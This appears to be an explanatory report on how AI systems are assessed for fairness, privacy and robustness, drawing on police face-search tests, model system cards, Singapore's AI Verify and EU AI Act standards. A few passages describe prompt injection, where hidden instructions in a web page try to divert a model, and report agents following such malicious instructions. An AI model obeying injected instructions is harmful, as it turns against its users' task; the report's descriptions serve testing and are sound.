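# Assessing the fairness, privacy and robustness of AI systems to a common standard

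## Fairness, privacy and robustness, and what it means to assess them

An assessment of an AI system is a structured judgement of whether the system has a stated property. Companies that build AI systems assess them before release. Customers, independent auditors and public authorities also assess them, with different methods and for different reasons. Much of this work concerns fairness, privacy and robustness. A fair system does not treat people or groups differently without good reason. A system that protects privacy does not reveal personal information about the people in its data. A robust system keeps performing acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Responsibility usually falls on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work, as an employer does with a tool that screens job applicants.

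### The three properties

Fairness has many definitions. A serviceable one, from *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), is the extent to which a system avoids unjustified differences in outcomes for people or groups based on their characteristics. Measurement can establish that a difference exists, but deciding whether it is unjustified requires argument and often law. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, also counted the ability to seek and obtain relief as part of fairness in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Tests of a model's outputs cannot assess that ability.

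In testing, facial recognition software used by British police produced false matches more often for Black and Asian people than for White people. Police use it to search a national database of custody photographs for faces that match a picture of an unknown person, such as a CCTV or phone image. The database holds about 19 million images and police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it had commissioned. The software scores stored faces for similarity to the picture and can discard those below a set threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), measured its errors with photographs of 401 people and a test database of about 180,000 images. When the person searched for was not in the database, any match was a mistake. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White subjects,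 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A false match can put an innocent person's face on an investigator's list, so the people at risk are those whose photographs the police already hold.

Owotogbe and colleagues define privacy as the extent to which a system protects personal or sensitive information from unauthorised access, disclosure, leakage or inference. Through inference, an outsider may be able to work out something about a person from a model's behaviour even though the model never states it. Models also disclose personal information directly. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT gave out my address and phone number* (2026) relays the case of a software developer in Israel who began to get customer service calls after Google's chatbot Gemini gave out his number. The usual explanation is that such numbers were in the model's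 training text, but this is an assumption.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving in ways specified as acceptable when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. The change, or perturbation, may be accidental, such as poor lighting, or deliberate, such as an attacker altering an image to fool the software. No test can cover robustness to every change, so the tester has to specify the changes first. For example, a classifier that copes with a stated level of random noise may still fail in fog.

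The National Physical Laboratory found that the police search software, with no threshold applied, ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The test photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, and the laboratory noted that image quality would vary in operation. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some users were submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces in them, which made the system less able to return reliable matches, as Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) recounts from the Guardian's coverage. The near-perfect test score therefore offered little guidance on the pictures some officers were using.

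### Tests, assessments, audits and certificates

A test produces a measurement, such as the number of errors the software makes on a set of photographs. To turn that number into a verdict, an assessor needs a claim, meaning a testable statement that a named system has a property, under stated conditions and within a stated limit, called the acceptance criterion. Suppose a provider had said that version 5.5 of the police software, at a threshold of 0.8, returns false matches in no more than 1% of searches for any ethnic group. (The 1% is for illustration.) The laboratory's figures would contradict that claim. Without the 1% limit, readers will disagree about whether 4% is a lot.

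The laboratory set its own criteria. It would count the software as equitable if performance did not vary between groups, or if any variation was either not statistically significant or inconsequential for the people concerned in actual use. Anyone can check the first two criteria by calculation. Deciding whether variation is inconsequential takes judgement, which is probably unavoidable, but two careful assessors could reach different conclusions from the same results.

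An audit assesses evidence against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. The evidence includes test results, logs, monitoring records and documentation. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a test yields observations, while an auditor must judge whether the evidence is adequate for the conclusion and state the limits of that judgement. How much evidence an auditor can gather depends on the access the provider allows.

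Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. If the certificate covers only how a company manages AI development, a buyer cannot learn the error rates of any particular model from it. Accreditation is official recognition that the auditor or laboratory doing the assessment is competent and impartial.

Usage in the field is looser than these definitions suggest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, separates evaluation, which measures or characterises a system, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. It treats an audit as a systematic assessment that may draw on both. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examining the technology and "assurance" for examining both technology and process,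 partly because "audit" sounds punitive. The High-Level Expert Group on AI included independence in its definition of an audit, but companies routinely refer to internal audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) surveyed methods for assessing risk and found no single standard process or common vocabulary. Customers therefore learn very little from a provider's announcement of a successful audit unless the provider also states who examined what, and against which criteria.

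### Who makes the assessment

The international vocabulary for this kind of work, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), sorts assessors by their relation to the thing they assess. First-party work is self-assessment, by the organisation that provides the product. Second-party work comes from someone with a user's interest in it, typically a customer. Third-party work comes from someone independent of the provider and with no such interest. For an AI system, a third-party auditor is thus independent of both provider and deployer. (The title phrase has a narrower meaning in European product law, where a conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before sale.)

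In this scheme, who controls an assessment matters more than who employs the assessor. A consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. In the face-search test, the Home Office both bought the software and commissioned the laboratory to examine it. The commission alone does not make the test second-party work, but it would be if the Home Office had also controlled the test.

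ISO/IEC lists regulators among those who represent users' interests, along with consumer groups and purchasing agents. For AI, it is more useful to treat public authorities as a separate group, since a regulator acts under a legal mandate that a customer lacks. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audits police use of facial recognition. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports good practice and areas for improvement, and says the ICO is following up its recommendations with the forces. One of those forces, Essex Police, had paused its live facial recognition before the audit, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

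Self-assessment can have consequences, and it draws on access to the inside of the system that outsiders rarely match. The weakness of self-assessment is credibility. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a structural conflict of interest in companies that must judge the safety of products they are in a hurry to sell, and pressure on internal teams to narrow a review or sign it off early. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote its list for self-assessment, but its members added a disclaimer that they did not guarantee that a system assessed with the list would meet the list's requirements.

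### Models and the systems around them

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The system is everything that people build around the model, including the data that feeds it, the settings, the interface and the staff who act on the results. In the police search, the model produces similarity scores. A trained operator then inspects the candidates, and an investigating officer reviews any match and looks for other evidence. The Home Office relies on these manual checks to stop a biased match from leading to a wrongful arrest. The National Physical Laboratory stated that its test left them out. Inspectors who examined the checks in 2026 found that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that some did too little to corroborate matches before acting. They also found custody images that the police should have deleted, a privacy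 failure that a test of the matching model would not have revealed.

Even so, more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system, according to a count by Rismani and colleagues cited in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026).

The gap is wider for general-purpose language models than for single-purpose classifiers. A classifier takes one kind of input and returns one of a few outputs, such as "select" or "reject", so a tester who knows the right answers can count the errors. A language model produces open-ended text, and one model may be used in thousands of products, each with different instructions and connected to different data. The company that trained the model cannot foresee every use, and the companies that build on it usually cannot inspect how it was trained.

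A test of the model alone can miss privacy and robustness problems in the system around it. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) reports an experiment by the technology site Futurism in which the chatbot Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures. Such addresses can come from the model's training data or from a web search that the product runs for the user. The harm to the person is the same either way, but a privacy test of the model alone would miss the search. Davis and colleagues report that Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. Belo's service was fragile because it depended on a supplier. Only an assessment of the whole system would have revealed this, since the model was no less accurate than before.

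### Why a common standard matters

The face-search results also show how much discretion an assessor has when the method isn't fixed. At a threshold of 0.9, on the same test photographs, the software produced no false matches, so a report confined to false matches at that setting would show no gap between groups. However, the share of correct identifications at 0.9 was 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects. At 0.8, the false-match rate for Asian subjects was a hundred times the rate for White subjects. A provider free to choose the threshold and the measure could publish only the most flattering of these accurate results.

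Deployers have preferences too. Police forces persuaded the authorities to reverse a measure against the known bias after complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects, according to documents described in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Differences between software versions further complicate assessment. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were running version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and that the vendor said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. The vendor may well be right, but checking would require running both versions on the same photographs, at thresholds chosen in a comparable way, and reporting the same measures for each.

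Robustness results are at least as hard to compare. Owotogbe and colleagues note that evaluations differ in the changes they apply, the severity of those changes, the datasets, the metrics and the acceptance criteria. Two providers can both report 90% accuracy "under noise" even though they measured quite different things.

These complaints date back to at least 2021, when *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) observed that there was still no accepted or standardised approach to assessing the impact of AI systems or providing assurance about them. It warned that unless governments took an active part, industry might capture the standards and "mark their own work". Clark himself worked in the industry, at Anthropic. Progress since then has been slow, at least in research on whole systems. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents on system-level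 audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed proposed a method rather than applying an existing one.

One can reasonably object to standardising the tests themselves, because a method that suits a face-matching system may be useless for a chatbot, and a fixed test gives providers a reason to tune their products to it. Owotogbe and colleagues accept that methods need to vary, so they set out what any robustness audit should support instead of prescribing one procedure. A common standard could similarly fix how providers state claims, who sets the limits and what every report must disclose, but let the choice of measure depend on the use. Europe's harmonised standards, which give providers a recognised way to show that they meet the law, are one attempt at common rules.

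### An invented hiring model

Methods are easier to compare using numbers small enough to check by hand. In this invented example, a provider sells a single-purpose model for screening job applicants, and an employer deploys it. The model either selects applicants for the next stage or rejects them. Of the people who apply, 1,000 state whether they belong to group A or group B. In each group, the model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

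| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified | 300 | 160 |
| Unqualified | 300 | 240 |
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 128 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 48 |
| All selected | 300 | 176 |

The invented example assumes that someone knows which applicants are qualified. Real employers seldom know this, especially about the applicants they reject. The table leaves out another 100 applicants, who did not state their group.

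## How providers, auditors and governments assess AI systems today

### What developers of language models report

A company that releases a large language model usually publishes a system card with it, which describes how the company tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It has more than 200 pages, including 40 on capabilities, nine on attacks through hidden instructions and seven on bias and integrity. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. In November, it announced an upgrade in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Judging by Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new version's card covers topics in much the same order.

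Anthropic tests its models for demographic bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a public set of questions about short invented scenes. In one scene, the new members of a book club meet its two organisers, aged 78 and 22, and the model has to say which of them was forgetful. The scene gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the right answer. Anthropic reports accuracy on both kinds of question and a bias score, which is positive if the model's errors lean towards social stereotypes and negative if they lean away from them.

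Mythos 5.1 scored 100% accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions and 89.9% on the clarified ones, up from 84.1% for Mythos 5 on the latter. Its bias score on the clarified questions was −0.91%, meaning it was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype than when it would have contradicted one. Its bias score on the ambiguous questions was 0.03%, which means little because the model made almost no errors. The ambiguous questions now barely distinguish recent Claude models. BBQ is also very different from most decisions that affect people. For example, an employer considering Claude for screening would learn very little from BBQ about whether the model would select applicants from different groups at similar rates.

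Anthropic also tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposing sides on 150 topics. Another Claude model grades whether the two answers in a pair are comparable in depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and Mythos 5 94.9%. Automatic grading is the only practical way to assess so many answers, but a grader from the same family may share the blind spots of the model it grades.

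OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists only one bias evaluation in its contents. It tests what OpenAI calls first-person fairness, meaning whether ChatGPT treats its own users differently according to who they seem to be. The study that introduced the idea used users' names as the signal and covered two genders, four races and ethnicities, and 66 tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that not everyone tells ChatGPT their name, that other information probably matters too, and that the work dealt mainly with English. The Decoder also reports OpenAI's finding that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed political bias. OpenAI wrote the definitions of bias itself and developed them mainly for English-language and US contexts.

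| Test | Developer | What differs between cases | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Anthropic | The people in an invented scene | Correct answers, and the direction of the errors |
| Political even-handedness | Anthropic | The political side a request takes | A model's grade for each pair of answers |
| First-person fairness | OpenAI | The user's name | Differences between the answers users get |
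| Political bias in real use | OpenAI | Whatever users happen to ask | The share of answers that OpenAI's definitions count as biased |

The results in this table cannot be compared with one another. Anthropic's 98.3% comes from paired requests designed to provoke a difference, while OpenAI's 0.01% comes from ordinary traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with politics. The only valid comparisons are between Claude models in the same card, and even these need some care. On BBQ, Anthropic switched off extended reasoning except in models that cannot run without it. It had also updated the software that runs the test, so the figures for older models differ slightly from those in earlier cards. BBQ and the even-handedness test are public, so anyone could run them on every company's models with the same settings and get comparable numbers.

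Developers mostly compare a new model with their own previous one. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra calls the model significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave its automated content-safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These comparisons help someone deciding whether to upgrade, but they don't help much in judging whether either model is good enough, because that requires an acceptance criterion.

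Robustness in Anthropic's cards largely means resistance to attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, hoping the model will obey them. Anthropic tests for this in coding, computer use and web browsing, and brings in outside attackers. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of such attacks. OpenAI expanded the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, a caution that also applies to any robustness test.

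An AI system's test results can depend more on the instructions a product gives its model than on which version of the model it uses. In extended test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged 60% of Fable 5.1's responses appropriate, plus or minus 14 points, when the model ran without a system prompt (a product's standing instructions to its model). With the system prompt from Anthropic's own consumer product, the figure was 94%, plus or minus 7, a difference larger than the margins of error can explain. The previous model, Fable 5, had scored 58% without a system prompt, which is statistically indistinguishable from Fable 5.1's result. A company that builds on Fable 5.1 with its own instructions cannot assume that either of the newer model's figures applies to its product.

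Privacy gets the least attention. The contents list of the Fable 5.1 card has no section on it. The card describes some relevant practices, such as a web crawler that avoids pages that require a login, but these don't show what the trained model will reveal. The closest test is a set of conversations in which someone seeks help with tracking or surveillance. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse on these than Opus 5. They measure whether the model will help a user invade somebody's privacy, but not whether it has memorised that person's address.

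In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues reviewed 186 reports developers issued with their models and 183 post-release evaluations. The developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias had declined over time. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias more broadly and rigorously, but they cannot say with any authority where a model's training data came from.

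### A self-assessment from start to finish

System cards describe results that a company has chosen to publish. A small academic case gives a better view of the whole process, including its difficulties. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a system that recognises emotions from faces, found shortcomings, improved it and assessed it again. This was a self-assessment, despite the paper's title, because no recognised body issued a certificate. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films a visitor's face and an interactive film changes in response to the emotion detected.

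The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is in effect a long questionnaire covering six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first judges how much risk the system carries on each dimension. For every criterion that applies, the assessor then collects technical data, documentation and operating records to argue that the system meets it.

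An earlier attempt by the same group stalled because the installation's original software, EmoPy, was no longer under development, so they could list its faults but not fix them. This time they rebuilt the model from the published descriptions as a baseline they could change. They then made an improved version with a larger network, more photographs and a different training method, and went through the questionnaire again.

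They assessed only reliability and fairness. They had rated both as medium risk, but left out other dimensions with the same rating for lack of time. They also said they were more interested in the process than in complete coverage. That is reasonable for a research paper, but it meant that nobody assessed data protection in a system that films people's faces.

| | Baseline model | Improved model |
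|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% (validation data) | 68.19% (test data) |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Group labels on the photographs | None at first | Gender, race and age |

Testing revealed a fault that the baseline model's documentation did not show. The documentation consisted mainly of accuracy figures and tables showing which emotions the model confused with which, and neither indicated how uncertain its predictions were. Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to the answer it picks. This model chooses among four emotions (anger, fear, calm and surprise), so blind guessing would give each of them 25%. The baseline was right more than half the time, but its confidence was only about 27%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four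 options of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4).

The improvement in confidence is harder to interpret than Autischer and colleagues suggest. They trained the baseline with a method that does not push its outputs to behave like sound probabilities, and the improved model with one that does, so the change of method probably explains some of the rise. Higher confidence is also not always better. If 78.7% is an average over all the test photographs, the improved model is overconfident, since it is right only 68% of the time. An assessor would do better to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy than to look for higher confidence.

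The accuracy figures have a similar problem. The group measured the baseline's accuracy on validation data, which developers use to steer training, and the improved model's on separate test data from a larger collection. For that collection, the group had added a third source of photographs and halved the number of calm faces. Some of the 14-point gain may therefore come from the change in photographs. Running both models on the same test photographs would have shown whether it did.

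Reliability had a clear acceptance criterion, a minimum accuracy of 60%, and the improved model met it. When the group altered the photographs to simulate dark lighting, headscarves or stray hair, accuracy stayed above 66% in every case but one. On blurred photographs it fell to 54.89%. Autischer and colleagues accepted this because whoever runs the installation can keep its camera in focus. That argument is sound for an art installation but would fail for the British police search, where officers submit whatever pictures they have.

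The paper gives no such numerical limit for fairness. Accuracy was 69.78% for female faces and 66.22% for male faces. By race, it was nearly 70% for Caucasian, 67% for Asian and 62% for African-American people, and the group called the largest gap, 7.85 points, acceptable. The photographs came without labels for sex or race, so another model supplied them, and its mistakes will have made these comparisons somewhat less accurate. The gap by age was much larger. Accuracy exceeded 68% for people under 70 but was 45.61% for those aged 70 and over. The group noted that old people were not the installation's main audience, and said it could not find more photographs of them.

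The verdict was nonetheless that demographic gaps were within acceptable bounds across all tested categories. This is hard to reconcile with a gap of more than 22 points. To their credit, Autischer and colleagues disclosed the figure and said it would need fixing before certification for other uses. But a reader who saw only the verdict would not know about the gap, and an assessor with no stake in the system might well have withheld the verdict.

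### What outside auditors offer

Third-party auditors are supposed to be detached from the companies whose systems they assess. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, contrast them with companies' internal audit teams. Internal teams check source code, training data and model quality, and can get problems fixed before release. However, companies organise this work in different ways and seldom share the results outside the company, so the public has little trust in it. External auditors examine much the same evidence, along with system logs and technical documents, and may interview the people involved. If they start only after a system is in use, any harm can continue until somebody acts on their findings.

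"External audit" covers several different services. Certification bodies check how a company manages AI against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that, as Autischer and colleagues point out, is not a technical specification for individual systems. Other firms calculate selection rates for hiring tools, a market that New York City created by requiring bias audits. In the EU, member states designate notified bodies, independent organisations that assess certain high-risk products before sale. Journalists and academics also do audits, often without the provider's help. Verma and colleagues give the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that reported bias against Black defendants in COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending.

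Outside assessments of the most capable language models concentrate on risks other than fairness, privacy and robustness. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access and five tasks for capability testing. It framed its work around two explicit claims about whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is good practice because readers can tell exactly what METR was trying to establish. But neither claim concerns fairness, privacy or robustness, and METR said it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR was not paid for the work. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Verma and colleagues write that external audits result in objective reports, which seems too generous as a general rule when the assessed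 company can help edit them.

Auditors can choose from many software tools, including free toolkits that calculate fairness measures and others that generate attacks on a model. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025), Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and compared their needs with the tools available. Many tools helped people set standards or evaluate a system, but far fewer helped them discover harms or act on them. The study recommended that the field move beyond evaluation tools and build a fuller infrastructure for accountability.

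Besides the lack of settled procedures, Verma and colleagues say that documentation is often poor because developers who work on several projects at once tend to regard it as slow and optional. In the invented hiring example, an auditor could compute the model's error rates in minutes, but only with a record of which applicants were qualified, who decided that, and on what basis. Toolkits can't recover this information if the provider never wrote it down.

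### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's government tried to address both the missing procedure and the missing paperwork by building AI Verify, a toolkit that companies run on their own systems. A foundation set up by the government maintains it. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample of the toolkit's output for a mock model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default.

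The company supplies the model and test data, and the AI Verify toolkit runs three technical tests, for explainability, robustness and fairness. Separately, the company works through 85 process checks, such as whether it has a strategy for choosing fairness measures. It marks each one "Yes" (meaning it has documentary evidence), "No" or "Not applicable". The toolkit then combines the test results and the company's answers in a report arranged under 11 principles, with recommendations and an explanation of the results. A company that edits the report may no longer call it an AI Verify report.

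In the fairness test, the company selects a sensitive attribute, here gender, and uses a decision tree to choose suitable measures. The sample uses the false discovery rate (the share of people the model puts in a class who do not belong there) and the negative predictive value (the share of the model's negative predictions that are correct). The differences between the genders ranged from 0.006 to 0.04, where zero would be ideal. The toolkit sets no limit on these differences, and the report recommends no further action if the company considers them negligible and acceptable.

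The robustness test alters the test data in ways intended to change the model's predictions, then compares accuracy before and after. In the sample, accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. The explanatory text describes the drop as large and suggests remedies, such as adding noise to the training data. The summary page near the front shows three out of three tests "successfully run", which means only that the software finished running them. A hurried reader could easily think the model had passed.

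The explainability test ranks the factors that most affect the model's predictions. In the sample, which uses mock data, they include age, gender and race. Any auditor of a real lender would ask why the model used race at all. The standard recommendation is only that the company consider sharing the factors with its stakeholders, or grouping them into broader categories if they are sensitive. The example shows how little a toolkit can do with its results unless someone has defined what would be unacceptable.

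Privacy is not one of the 11 principles and has no technical test. It comes up in the process checks, such as those on security, data governance and whether the company tells people how it uses their personal data. In the sample report, the company answered "Yes" to 32 of the 85 checks, "No" to 29 and "Not applicable" to 24. The report gives no overall verdict. According to the report, the 29 "No" answers may leave risks for the company to assess or mitigate, and the company should review its reasons for them periodically.

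AI Verify is therefore first-party assessment with government tools. It gives companies a common format, which system cards lack. Two lenders that used it would answer the same checklist and present their results in the same order, so a customer could easily see which checks each had skipped. The lenders might still use different fairness measures, test for different attributes and set different limits. The sample dates from 2023 and covers a simple classifier. The foundation has since released a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, for testing applications built on language models.

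### National testing bodies

Several governments also have institutes that test AI models, but the best known do little on fairness or privacy. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said then that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute tests leading models before release. According to Mowshowitz's outline of the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the institute's work appears there under alignment.

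The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Some of this work bears on robustness. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In these tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

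CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has a much longer record of assessing fairness in one narrow field, face recognition. For years the institute has tested software that developers submit on large collections of photographs and published error rates by demographic group. It uses the same photographs and measures for every developer's software, so readers can compare the results directly, which they cannot do with the system cards. This works because face recognition is a single task with right answers, and nobody has an equivalent test for the open-ended output of a chatbot.

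In Europe, bodies with older mandates do most of the work on fairness and privacy. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which tested the police search software, is a measurement institute. The ICO audits police forces under data protection law. In France, the data protection regulator, the CNIL, joined with the national cybersecurity agency and others in 2025 to develop PANAME, a tool for testing whether models leak personal data. Bodies like these can examine a particular use in some depth, but they tend to assess one system at a time, after somebody has decided that the system should be examined.

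## The standards and laws an assessment can be held to

From 2 December 2027, a provider will have to show that a tool for screening job applicants meets a list of legal requirements before selling it in the EU. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk and places heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, so the invented hiring model would be high-risk too. The duties are broad, and the EU has left the detail to technical standards, most of which are unfinished.

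### From a legal duty to a test

Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine the data they use to train, validate and test a high-risk system for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps against any they find. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Article 10 sets no limit on how far the system's results may differ between groups. A provider could train the invented hiring model on excellent data and still find that it selects group A more often than group B. Whether that difference is lawful depends mainly on discrimination law.

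Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The invented hiring model makes the right decision on 800 of its 1,000 applicants, so its provider could declare an accuracy of 80%, but Article 15 contains no figure to compare that with. The article treats resistance to errors and faults as robustness and resistance to deliberate attacks as cybersecurity, whereas machine learning researchers often call both "robustness". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) aims to connect the legal terms with the research.

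Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such duties into something a provider can test. Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" and standards bodies have filled in the technical details at the European Commission's request. The Commission explained this system in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI, the standards bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes a draft, and the national bodies open it to public comment (the "enquiry") and then normally hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

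Before citation, a standard is only voluntary guidance. Once it is cited, authorities treat a provider that follows it as meeting the requirements the standard covers, a legal effect called the presumption of conformity. An authority can still rebut the presumption, according to the law firm CMS's guide, *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*.

A standard for the robustness of hiring tools could name a perturbation, such as misspelt job titles, set the number of CVs to alter, and cap the share of decisions that may change as a result. The provider would then have a claim to test and an acceptance criterion. Much of this is in the Commission's checklist for reviewing drafts, under which requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should be reproducible and show compliance objectively. When about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the AI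 drafts in February 2025, the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

It is hard to add more detail to a standard that has to serve every sector. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Commission recognised this in its request, asking for at least a range of technical options that providers could choose from to suit a system's purpose. The planned standards did not yet offer such a range. A single limit for CV-sorting software and surgical robots would make no sense, so the standards may well end up requiring providers to set and justify their own limits.

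### When a provider may assess itself

Under Article 43, the provider does the conformity assessment itself for most uses on the Act's high-risk list. The provider of the hiring model would check its own quality management system and technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Authorities can ask for the documents later, but no outsider has to see the test results before the tool goes on sale.

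| High-risk system | Who makes the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and other listed uses outside biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems without such standards, or with standards only partly applied | A notified body |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that product's own law requires |

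A public supervisor replaces the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if standards fail to appear, and these count in the same way as harmonised standards.

Harmonised standards therefore matter most in biometrics, where applying them lets a provider avoid an outside assessment. The Act groups emotion recognition with biometrics. If the high-risk rules applied today, a company selling a system like the art installation that Autischer and colleagues assessed themselves would need a notified body to assess it, because the technical standards do not exist. The provider of a hiring tool could still assess its own system, but without a standard to cite, it would have to make its own case that 80% accuracy is appropriate.

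A tool that can deprive people of jobs does not obviously need less outside scrutiny than an art installation. The Act's preamble justifies the general rule limiting outside assessment on the grounds that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety, and describes the limit as suitable for an initial phase.

General-purpose language models come under separate rules. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission points developers to a code of practice, but following it cannot give them a presumption of conformity. A company that builds a screening tool on such a model must still assess the tool as a high-risk system.

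### One standard finished, and a later deadline

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. A revised request in June 2025 extended it to August, which they also missed.

That October they took emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group would finish six delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC called these measures exceptional and temporary. Comments made during the enquiry would then have to wait for the standard's next version, so a provider could gain a presumption of conformity from a text with known objections still unanswered.

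EN 18286 is the only harmonised standard under the EU AI Act to have taken legal effect so far. It sets out how providers can establish the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a provider organises its work, not how well any one model performs.

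The missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Those rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

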